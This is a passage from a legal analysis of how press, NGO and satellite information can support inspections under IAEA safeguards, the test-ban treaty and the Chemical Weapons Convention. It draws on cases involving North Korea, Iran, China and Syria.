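### Access under the Additional Protocol

With a Protocol in force, the secretariat can demand access without asking the Board. Article 4 requires it to have a question about the correctness and completeness of the state's Protocol declarations, or to have found an inconsistency in them. It must give its reasons in writing, normally at least 24 hours before access. Before requesting access, it must give the state a chance to clear the matter up, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it may not draw conclusions until the state has had that chance.

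Access to a place that the state has not declared falls under Article 5.c, which covers "any location specified by the Agency". Inspectors start with environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. The state can ask for managed access, such as a route through the building that avoids commercial secrets, but this must not stop inspectors from resolving the question. If the state is "unable" to let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. The clause does not offer this alternative to a state that is merely unwilling.

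Article 4 also forbids the Agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors therefore need a specific question about a particular place, and cannot work through a list of industrial buildings in the hope of finding something. Outside reports often provide such a question.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, and analysis of the samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. The declared plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same process. The Agency's own measurements therefore showed that the state's information was inadequate.

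The samples could not show where the rest of the waste was. The United States gave the Agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. The photographs showed that the building had a lower floor, which the builders had covered with earth.

Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and objected to the Agency's use of a hostile state's intelligence. Blix then showed the photographs to the Board behind closed doors, and on 25 February the Board decided that access was essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that the Agency could not verify that no material had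 gone to weapons, and reported the case to the Security Council, but the special inspection never took place.

The inspectors' samples legally justified the demand, and the Agency used another state's photographs to decide where to direct it. Non-state information played no formal part. The Agency has not formally demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since then (Romania had invited one in 1992), so there is no precedent for one based only on press or NGO information.

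### Natanz and Arak, 2002–2003

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American NGO, published commercial satellite images of both sites and concluded that Natanz was probably a uranium enrichment plant. Some journalists have since reported that an intelligence service gave the exiles their information. If so, the claim originated with a state, although no state made it in its own name.

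Iran had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. In September 2002 the Agency's Director General, ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice-president whether the press reports were true, rather than requesting a special inspection. Iran agreed to a visit, which took place after some delay in February 2003. During the visit, Iran told ElBaradei that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz.

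Iran could say that it had not yet been obliged to declare the two projects. The annex to its agreement then contained the original version of a rule known as Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, that version required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. In February 2003 Iran accepted a modified version, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. The heavy water plant at Arak was not a nuclear facility under the agreement. The exiles had therefore exposed two important projects without proving that Iran had broken its agreement.

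The Agency's follow-up produced the proof of a breach. The Agency established, with confirmation from the supplying state, that Iran had imported natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The exiles had also named a workshop in Tehran, Kalaye Electric. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there, arguing that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to. The Board urged Iran to reconsider, and it allowed sampling in August 2003. The samples contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with undeclared nuclear material. A legal paper from the Hudson Institute quotes the Agency's conclusion that "many aspects" of the programme had gone undeclared, in breach of the agreement. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

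This is probably the best example of non-state information changing the course of a safeguards case. The exiles prompted the question and the NGO helped the public understand what was at stake, but Iran's own answers, another state's confirmation and the inspectors' samples established the breaches. Iran also admitted the inspectors to Natanz and Kalaye on a formally voluntary basis, so the case does not show that a press report can compel access.

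### The undeclared locations in Iran, 2018–2020

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared the material with the IAEA. In September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material at Turquzabad, another site in the city. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium.

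In July and August 2019 the Agency sent Iran three letters about three other places, asking about a metal disc of natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian, possible uranium processing at Varamin and explosive tests near Marivan. In January 2020 it asked for access to the Varamin and Marivan sites under the Additional Protocol, which Iran had been applying provisionally since January 2016. It did not ask to visit Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had razed years earlier.

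Iran refused. It told the Agency that it would "not recognize any allegation on past activities" (IAEA, 2020), because the 2015 nuclear deal and a Board resolution that December had closed the subject. In *Communication dated 4 March 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2020, INFCIRC/933), Iran also relied on Article 4.c of the Protocol, under which a request "shall specify the reasons for access". Iran said that the copies of papers the Agency had given it were neither authentic nor open-source. The papers came from what Israel itself described as a secret operation, so Iran claimed that fabricated intelligence created no obligation. Iran added that it was not refusing inspections in general. It had received 44 of the 60 complementary accesses that the Agency carried out in Iran's group of states in 2018.

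In its March report to the Board, the IAEA (2020) said it had answered that its requests were "strictly in accordance with" the safeguards agreement and the Protocol and had nothing to do with the 2015 deal. In January it had complained that Iran had neither opened the two places nor offered another way to resolve the questions. Article 5.c requires a state that cannot give access to offer such an alternative.

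### Whether a state may reject a question because of its source

The Agency's position is stronger, at least on the text. Article 4.c requires reasons, but it does not say they must be proven or come from a certain kind of source. Iran did receive reasons, and its complaint was that it did not believe them. If that were enough, a state could defeat any request by calling the document behind it a forgery. A visit is often the best way to check the allegation. A dust sample from Varamin would show whether uranium had been there, without anyone having to rely on Israel's claim.

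Iran nevertheless had a reasonable concern that a hostile government could give the Agency false leads to send inspectors to one military site after another. The Protocol offers some protection, since the state can clarify first and can ask for managed access, and inspectors at an undeclared place begin with sampling. The duty to give reasons also helps. If the Agency wrote only that "information available to the Agency" pointed to a certain building, it would satisfy Article 4.c poorly, if at all.

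A press or NGO report likewise does not bind the state, but the state must answer an Agency question that meets the conditions of paragraph 69 or Articles 2.c and 4, even if the Agency would never have asked it without the report. In 2020 Iran seemed to accept that published material was a better basis for a question, since it complained that the Israeli papers were not open-source. By June 2025 it had dropped that distinction, objecting in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) to unverified information from open sources as well as to intelligence.

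No tribunal has ruled on the point. In June 2020 the Board addressed the refusal in a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), which stressed that states should facilitate access "as required when notified by the IAEA". In August Iran agreed to open both places, "voluntarily" according to the joint statement published by the IAEA (2020). That wording let Iran admit the inspectors without conceding that it had to.

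### From the samples to the finding of June 2025

The samples from Varamin and Marivan also contained uranium particles produced by human activity. The Agency could then base its questions on its own laboratory results instead of the Israeli papers. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol, and the Agency lost the right to complementary access. The comprehensive agreement remained in force, so Iran still had to report nuclear material, clarify its reports and cooperate with the Agency.

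The Board relied on these older duties. In November 2022 it decided, in the words of paragraph 18, that it was essential and urgent for Iran to explain the particles and give whatever access the Agency needed. No request for a special inspection preceded this decision. In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, which the Director General, Rafael Grossi, delivered on 31 May 2025.

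Iran replied that the assessment came "entirely" from Israeli claims, but its own comments on the four places show otherwise. On Marivan, it disputed third-party photographs of alleged neutron detectors. On Varamin, it said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, and that one poor satellite image could not show that containers had gone from there to Turquzabad. It did not deny that inspectors had found uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, but blamed sabotage. Sabotage is possible in principle, but here Iran was explaining physical evidence and no longer disputing Israel's documents.

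On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA later summarised the finding as concerning Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board also found under paragraph 19 that the Agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. The Agency had learned where to look from the Israeli papers, used commercial satellite images to help it follow changes at the sites, and taken samples whose results needed explaining. The non-compliance was Iran's failure to explain those results, so the Board did not need to decide whether each page of the archive was genuine.

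### Access and satellite images since the attacks

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. Grossi told the Board that a national law cannot create obligations for the Agency and that the safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA (2025)). In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on practical steps for the inspectors' return. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but none of the bombed ones, according to a later IAEA statement (IAEA (2025)). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran ended the arrangement the same day.

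Since then the Agency has relied heavily on commercially available images. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that such images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%. It asked to inspect the relevant parts of the complex. Iran replied the same day that the complex had been the target of illegal attacks. The Agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow, but told its members that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose" of that activity, as Newsday reported.

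The image of the traffic made the request more urgent, but the Agency did not need it to establish a right of access. Iran had declared the uranium and already had a duty to account for it and let inspectors verify it. The Agency is in a much weaker position when an image shows a place that the state has never declared.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Agency used commercial images to confirm damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a heavy water plant at Khondab. In June a diplomat told AFP that the images showed no more movement at the main sites, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The Agency could not determine from the images how much uranium was left or where it was. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that again declared it essential and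 urgent that Iran provide full information and access (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026).

By mid-November little had changed. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in June and September, but not the bombed facilities. The Agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. The Agency's inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

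Iran maintains that normal safeguards are "legally untenable" under threat of attack. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the November Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

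Under paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153, a state that concludes that unusual circumstances require it to limit access for an extended period must promptly make arrangements with the Agency so that the Agency can still do its job. The IAEA guidance gives a natural disaster or a nuclear accident as examples, and a bombed plant seems at least as good a reason. But the clause gives little support to an open-ended suspension, because it calls for another way of carrying out verification.

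Individuals may yet report some of what inspectors cannot see. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and that Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the Agency. If an Iranian engineer accepted the offer and the United States passed on the information, the Agency would receive it as third-party information from a state.

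### The undeclared hall, with and without a Protocol

Suppose first that the country with the hall has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The secretariat writes to ask whether the hall holds, or will hold, nuclear material. If the hall is an enrichment plant and the country applies the modified Code 3.1, the country should already have submitted the design information. Under the older rule, the country might not have to do so yet, as Iran argued about Natanz.

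The country answers within 30 days that the hall makes industrial pumps, and sends no documents. The Agency may now consider the state's information inadequate and ask for a special inspection. A cautious Director General would probably hesitate, because four images of a roof and a list of equipment with ordinary uses are much weaker evidence than the plutonium samples from North Korea. The secretariat would more likely look for support in other states' export reports and suggest a voluntary visit. If the country refused both the visit and a special inspection, the case would go to the Board, where a majority would have to agree that the matter was essential and urgent.

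With a Protocol in force, the secretariat can act much sooner. It asks the country to explain the hall, and if the reply leaves a question about the completeness of the country's declarations, it can send inspectors to take samples on 24 hours' notice. The country must give them access or make a serious effort to satisfy them some other way. A new hall may not have received any uranium yet, in which case the samples will probably be clean. Clean samples would not show what the hall is for, so the inspectors could then look inside, where the country would find it hard to claim that rows of centrifuges were pumps.

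For the customs records, the law does depend on who supplied the information. Under Article 2.a.(ix)(b), a state asked to confirm an import of equipment on the Protocol's control list must do so within 60 days, but only if "another State" gave the Agency the information about the export. The NGO's list of eleven shipments does not qualify. Before it could use this clause, the secretariat would have to find the same shipments in the exporting country's declarations or ask that country about them. If the equipment is not on the control list, the clause does not apply, and the secretariat must rely on its more general right to ask about the hall.

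## The test-ban treaty's closed list of grounds for an inspection

If the test-ban treaty ever comes into force, its rules on access will be stricter than the IAEA's, under which a newspaper article can prompt questions that eventually lead to an inspection. Only a state party, not the treaty's secretariat, will be able to request an on-site inspection, and it must base the request on information from two named sources, which do not include NGOs or the press. The treaty's rules on asking for an explanation are much looser. A state may ask another about almost anything that worries it, and the other state has 48 hours to answer.

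### What paragraph 37 allows

Paragraph 37 of Article IV, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires a state to base its request on one of two grounds, or on a combination of them:

- "information collected by the International Monitoring System", the treaty's own network of stations, which listen for vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and very low sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material;
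- "any relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", if the state obtained it "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

The list in paragraph 37 is closed. The drafters wrote "inter alia" where they wanted an open list, as they did for the measures that the Executive Council may take against a state, but they did not use it here. The word "technical" excludes a defector's account of what happened in a tunnel, however truthful. The words "obtained by" make the method of collection decisive, so a newspaper story does not count as information from national technical means just because a government believes it.

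The first ground specifies who must collect the information but not who must interpret it. If a university seismologist re-analyses the monitoring system's recordings and concludes that they show an explosion, that conclusion is a non-state finding, but a government that adopts it is still relying on information the system collected. This probably gives outside experts more scope to contribute than any other part of the procedure.

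A state can presumably also attach an NGO's report as background, since a request "based on" technical information may include other material. But the report could not substitute for technical information the state lacks.

### Why witnesses and the press are missing

The treaty's negotiators in Geneva argued mainly about intelligence. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, part of a 1997 history of the talks, reports that delegations understood the term "national technical means" differently. Some took it to cover only satellites and monitoring stations like those in the treaty's own network, while others thought it could include intercepted communications. Human and illegal sources, including whistleblowers, leaks and spies, were a further category. These sources might raise the alarm or help narrow down the area, but other states might be unable to check the information. Russia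 was among the states that opposed using such sources.

China and Pakistan wanted to keep national technical means out altogether. Pakistan's foreign minister said his country had experienced "undue harassment" and feared that accusers would use "subjective, selective and unreliable" information. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected that a few states controlled these means and that the rest would be at their mercy. Both countries also worried that the treaty would legitimize espionage, in which Western states were ahead.

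Several delegations offered compromises. Iran's draft allowed requests based only on the monitoring system, though states could send the secretariat supplementary information. France proposed giving national information less weight in the decision, and South Africa proposed that the organisation evaluate it. Australia's draft was the broadest, admitting "any relevant supplementary data or information", which could have included an NGO's report. The United States rejected the attempts to restrict national means and called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Clinton administration had heard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable if national means were restricted.

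The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, kept national technical means on the list and added the condition about international law. The Russians understood that condition to exclude espionage. The US government's analysis of the treaty, online as FAS's *Article IV*, mentions no such exclusion. It also argues that a reference to sovereignty in paragraph 5, the general clause on national technical means, adds no new limit. International law on peacetime spying is unsettled, so the wording alone does not show who was right.

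China complained that only a few states could see the evidence and that they could choose what to show. It is therefore a little odd that paragraph 37 allows a secret satellite photograph but leaves out a published report with its data attached, since the complaint applies much more to the photograph. The complaint does apply to press stories based on a leak or an unnamed official, and delegations that distrusted spies had little reason to trust those stories.

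### Asking for an explanation

Paragraphs 29 to 33 let a state raise "any matter which may cause concern about possible non-compliance" with the treaty's basic obligations, and they contain no list of sources. The state can ask the other state directly, which must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General for relevant information that the secretariat holds. It can also go through the Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The other state then has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 to pass the answer back. A state that is still dissatisfied can ask for further clarification and then request a meeting of the Council.

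A state could therefore open consultations on the basis of an NGO report alone. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a study by the British NGO VERTIC, similarly says that these provisions admit information "whether public or private". The state questioned must also answer much faster than under nuclear safeguards, where it would normally have 30 days.

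The state that receives the question could object that the information behind it is not objective. Paragraph 2 requires verification activities to be "based on objective information", and the treaty counts consultation as part of its verification regime. Information need not be official to be objective, however. An image with a date and coordinates that anyone can check seems to meet the test at least as well as a government's unexplained assertion, though an anonymous rumour would not. The state could also object to the subject of the question. The basic obligations are about nuclear explosions, so a report that merely shows new buildings at an old test site may raise no concern about a breach.

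Non-state information can also help the state being questioned. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999*, which implements the treaty, has a section on seeking information from "any person" who could help the government answer such a question. For example, a mining company's blasting records could explain a suspicious tremor.

How all this would work in practice is uncertain. According to Chalmers and Wingo, some negotiators wanted consultation to come before any inspection as a rule, while others feared that it would waste time as the evidence faded. Under the treaty, states "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, which leaves the disagreement unresolved. Officials began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 but shelved them a year later.

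### Three borderline sources

The treaty does not define national technical means. The FAS text gives the broad American view, which includes, among other things, nationally owned and operated sensors of the same kinds as the treaty network's, reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and other ground stations. A glossary in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* defines the term as the verification assets of individual states. Both descriptions suggest ownership or control by a state.

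A university's seismic array, a cluster of instruments, might record a tremor too weak for the treaty's stations to detect. The array very likely counts as a national technical means if the government owns it, or pays the university to run it for detecting tests. It probably does not if the university runs it for its own research and a ministry only downloads the data. The ministry could argue that its own data centre, which processed the recordings, is a national technical means. But the same argument would apply to anything else a government computer can download, so the list would no longer be closed.

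A commercial satellite image is harder to classify. A government that orders a company to photograph a certain valley on a certain day has directed the collection, so it can plausibly claim that the satellite was its instrument. That claim is much weaker if the government buys an old image from a catalogue after an NGO has published it. The Acronym Institute refers to "national or commercial" sources, which suggests that observers at the time distinguished between the two.

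One argument for the generous reading is fairness. Paragraph 4 gives all parties an equal right of verification, "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities". If bought images do not count, a country with its own spy satellites can support a request with a photograph of the valley, while a poorer country that bought an equally good one cannot. This argument supports accepting images that a government has ordered, but not accepting an NGO's conclusions about them.

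The third case, a cooperating national facility, is the easiest. Under paragraphs 27 and 28, a state can offer the organisation data from a station outside the treaty's network. The state pays for the secretariat to certify the station, and the Executive Council must agree to its designation. If a party asks, the treaty's data centre can then call on the station's data to help with consultations or with considering an inspection request. Because the station is a state's own and is still formally outside the International Monitoring System, its data fall under the second ground rather than the first.

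A government could perhaps sponsor the university's array for certification, because the paragraphs refer to "national monitoring stations" but do not require the state to own them. The university could not apply by itself. It is less clear whether a commercial satellite could qualify, and the Acronym Institute was unsure whether the arrangement covers technologies that the treaty's own network does not use.

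A request can go forward without a ruling on these questions. The Director-General checks that it contains the required items, and then the Council votes. A member that thinks a commercial image falls outside paragraph 37 can vote no, but the inspection goes ahead if enough other members disagree and vote yes.

### From the request to the vote

Under the treaty's Protocol, as *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) explains, a request must give the event's coordinates, estimated time and probable environment (underground or underwater, for instance). It must also include the state to be inspected, the boundaries of the inspection area, all the data behind the request, and details of any observer the requesting state wants to send. The requesting state must also report the results of any consultation or explain why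 there was none. The area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres.

An NGO's report would usually fail for lack of detail about the event itself, since satellite images may show a disturbed hillside but not the hour of any explosion. Once a state files a valid request, the timetable is tight.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The Director-General passes it to the state concerned |
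| 24 hours | The Director-General checks the contents and informs the Council and all other parties |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The state concerned replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council decides |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors report on progress, and continue unless a majority of the Council stops them |
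| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

Approval takes at least 30 votes from the Council's 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority objected, while China and others wanted to require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority in favour. According to the Acronym Institute, China made the 30-vote threshold, about three-fifths of the Council, a condition of signing the treaty.

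Non-state information could also reach the Council during those 96 hours. Under paragraph 44 the Director-General must pass on additional information about the event from any state party, and "any other information from within the Technical Secretariat" that he or she considers relevant. The first category is not limited to technical material, so a state could submit an NGO's images. The second might even cover a report that the NGO had emailed to the secretariat, if the Director-General chose to forward it. The secretariat has no duty to collect or study such reports. The treaty's clause on the secretariat's data centre mentions other relevant data only from states parties and international organisations.

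A state that adopts a weak finding risks penalties. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the secretariat's preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the state's right to request inspections and its right to sit on the Council. The NGO whose report misled the government faces no penalty under the treaty.

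### The allegation against China

The treaty has not yet entered into force, so there is no Executive Council, no right to an inspection and no duty to answer within 48 hours. The stations already send data to signatory states, but Tabassi and colleagues explain that, formally, the data may not be used to verify the treaty. Governments can still draw their own conclusions and announce them, as the United States did in 2026.

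On 6 February a US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The American case draws on data from PS23, a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the treaty's network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China denied the accusation.

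In a statement issued by the CTBTO (2026) on 6 February, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. In a second CTBTO (2026) statement, on 17 February, he confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. He said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

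The statements are compatible, but the second is more useful because it makes clear that something happened near the Lop Nur test site and that its cause is undetermined. A reader of the first might think that the stations had recorded nothing. Floyd could not properly have said much more, since the secretariat has no power to judge whether a state has complied.

Outside experts can discuss the cause freely. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains that two closely spaced jolts can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it made, or from earthquakes. The coordinates Floyd gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit an explosion and a collapse at one spot. But location estimates for such weak events can have large errors, so the distance is only weak evidence against that explanation.

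If the treaty had been in force and both countries had been parties, the United States could easily have met paragraph 37, because PS23 is part of the monitoring system and the paragraph sets no minimum strength for a signal. It could also have added anything its satellites had seen. It would have struggled to find 30 votes with data that the organisation itself called inconclusive. The inspection area would also have been awkward to draw, because 1,000 square kilometres could cover both sets of coordinates only as a narrow strip.

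An inspection might well have answered the question. Chalmers and Wingo report that inspectors would very likely find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. But they would have had to arrive soon after the event, because aftershocks and radioactive gases fade. The United States made its public accusation more than five years later.

Outside seismologists could not have filed the request, demanded an answer from China or addressed the Council in their own right. They could have published their analysis, and paragraph 10 protects the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. A government could have put that analysis in its request. The treaty also lets the Conference of the States Parties set up a scientific advisory board of independent experts, and lets the Director-General convene temporary expert groups, but both would be only advisory. The seismologists might still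 have considerable informal influence, because the secretariat is barred from giving a verdict and Council members without much expertise would have to trust either the accuser's reading of the signals or somebody else's.

This kind of work can be dangerous. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, since November 2024 on spying charges. His detention began before the public accusation, and the article does not link him to the 2020 event. The detention may still discourage colleagues who travel to China from publishing on the subject.

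Meanwhile, in September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report of quiet US talks with China amid doubts about its compliance. The talks resemble the consultations in paragraph 29 but have no deadline. On 30 September the United States also set off an underground chemical explosion, which officials said would help it detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

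### The compound over the shaft

Suppose, finally, that the treaty is in force and that the undeclared site the NGO reported is a fenced compound over a freshly dug shaft. The treaty bans explosions, so digging a shaft does not break it. Germany and Sweden proposed banning imminent preparations for a test, and Germany later suggested letting states at least raise them in consultations. The negotiators adopted neither idea.

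The second state can still ask what the shaft is for. If it relies on paragraph 29, the other government may reply that no explosion has taken place and that there is nothing to clarify. Article II, paragraph 5, is a safer basis because it obliges parties to consult on any matter relating to the treaty's object and purpose, but it sets no deadline for an answer.

The second state cannot get an inspection yet, because the sole purpose of an inspection is to find out whether an explosion has happened, and the state has no event to report. If the treaty's stations record a weak tremor in the district a month later, the state can base a request on that signal. It can then use the NGO's images to decide where to place its 1,000-square-kilometre inspection area within the uncertain area around the tremor's estimated location.

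## What may support an inspection or investigation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A state that wants inspectors to enter a suspected chemical weapons plant can attach an NGO's report to its request. Unlike the test-ban treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has no closed list of permitted sources, but under both treaties only a state can file the request. No state has requested such an inspection under the Convention since it took effect in 1997. Outside information has mattered far more in investigations of chemical attacks, above all in Syria. News reports sometimes prompted the OPCW to begin work there, and it depended on witnesses, photographs and objects that reached it through local people and NGOs.

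| Route | Who can start it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification (Article IX) | Any party | An answer within 10 days |
| Challenge inspection (Article IX) | Any party | Access to any site under another party's control |
| Investigation linked to a request for help (Article X) | A party that considers itself attacked or threatened | A rapid report, and assistance |
| Fact-Finding Mission in Syria | The Director-General | A finding on whether an attack took place |
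| Investigation and Identification Team | The Secretariat, once the mission has found use or likely use | A finding on who carried out the attack |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member state | A finding on whether an attack took place |

### From a question to a challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party may question another about any matter that "may cause doubt about compliance". The other party must reply within 10 days and explain how the information it provides resolves the doubt. The article does not restrict what may cause the doubt, so a newspaper story is enough.

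In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. By then Bellingcat, an investigative group, and several news organisations had published phone and travel records that pointed to officers of Russia's security service. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own.

A state can also put its question through the Executive Council, which passes it on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine "all available information and data". These experts normally come from the Secretariat, but if it has no suitable staff they may come from elsewhere, so a university chemist could be appointed. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can ask for a special session of the Conference.

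A state can request a challenge inspection without going through any of this, and the inspection can cover any place under another party's jurisdiction or control, whether declared or not. The request must contain "all appropriate information" behind the concern. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, repeats that phrase and lets the requesting state add anything else it considers necessary. Neither text excludes information from NGOs, the press or witnesses. The word "appropriate" also gives a government some room to withhold intelligence it does not want to reveal.

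The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and if necessary helps the state to correct it, but does not judge whether the information is true. The Council can stop the inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Three quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41, must vote to stop it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. The test-ban treaty instead requires 30 votes in favour before an inspection can go ahead.

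The NGO's report on the undeclared site would be useful in such a request. Part X calls for a diagram of the site with coordinates, and for a perimeter that runs at least 10 metres outside any building and does not cut through an existing fence. The NGO's last satellite image shows the building and the fence. The customs records would help explain the "nature and circumstances" of the suspected breach, especially if the state's own chemists set out why the equipment is suitable for making a nerve agent.

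The requesting state could propose the NGO's analyst as its observer. Article IX requires only that the observer represent the requesting state and be a national of that state or of a third state party. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

States have a duty to refrain from "unfounded" requests. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's penalties are harsher and can include losing the right to make further requests. An inspection that finds nothing does not by itself prove abuse. A state that had checked the NGO's evidence first could show that it acted in good faith, even if the plant turned out to make pesticide.

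### Why states have not asked for one

Governments have not always used inspections to test their suspicions. In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after the attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. It particularly questions the choice of one target.

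The timetable is one deterrent to requesting an inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter. Inspectors can watch the exits during part of that time and take samples just outside the perimeter, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. In five days, a competent operator could remove documents and clean a good deal of equipment. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused government would present the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser would have revealed its suspicions for no gain.

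A government may also worry about revealing an agent or a satellite's capabilities, or about a retaliatory request to inspect its own defence laboratories. The long disuse of the procedure has probably made governments more reluctant, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. A good NGO report would help only with the need to keep intelligence secret.

In Syria, governments had a further reason not to file a request. From 2014 they could get an investigation without one.

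### Who can start an investigation of an attack

A state can use Article IX to seek an investigation of another party's alleged use of chemical weapons. Under Article X, a party can ask for help if it considers that somebody has used chemical weapons against it, or that another state's prohibited activities threaten it. The Director-General must begin an investigation within 24 hours and normally report within 72. Article X also allows emergency assistance if the investigation "or other reliable sources" give sufficient proof that there are victims. Those other sources need not be states, so a hospital or aid organisation could supply the proof, though it could not make the original request.

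Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, requires the Director-General to brief the inspection team on additional information from the requesting state "or any other sources". Inspectors may visit hospitals and refugee camps, interview victims and medical staff, and collect samples. Once a state has started the procedure, an NGO's information can reach the inspectors directly.

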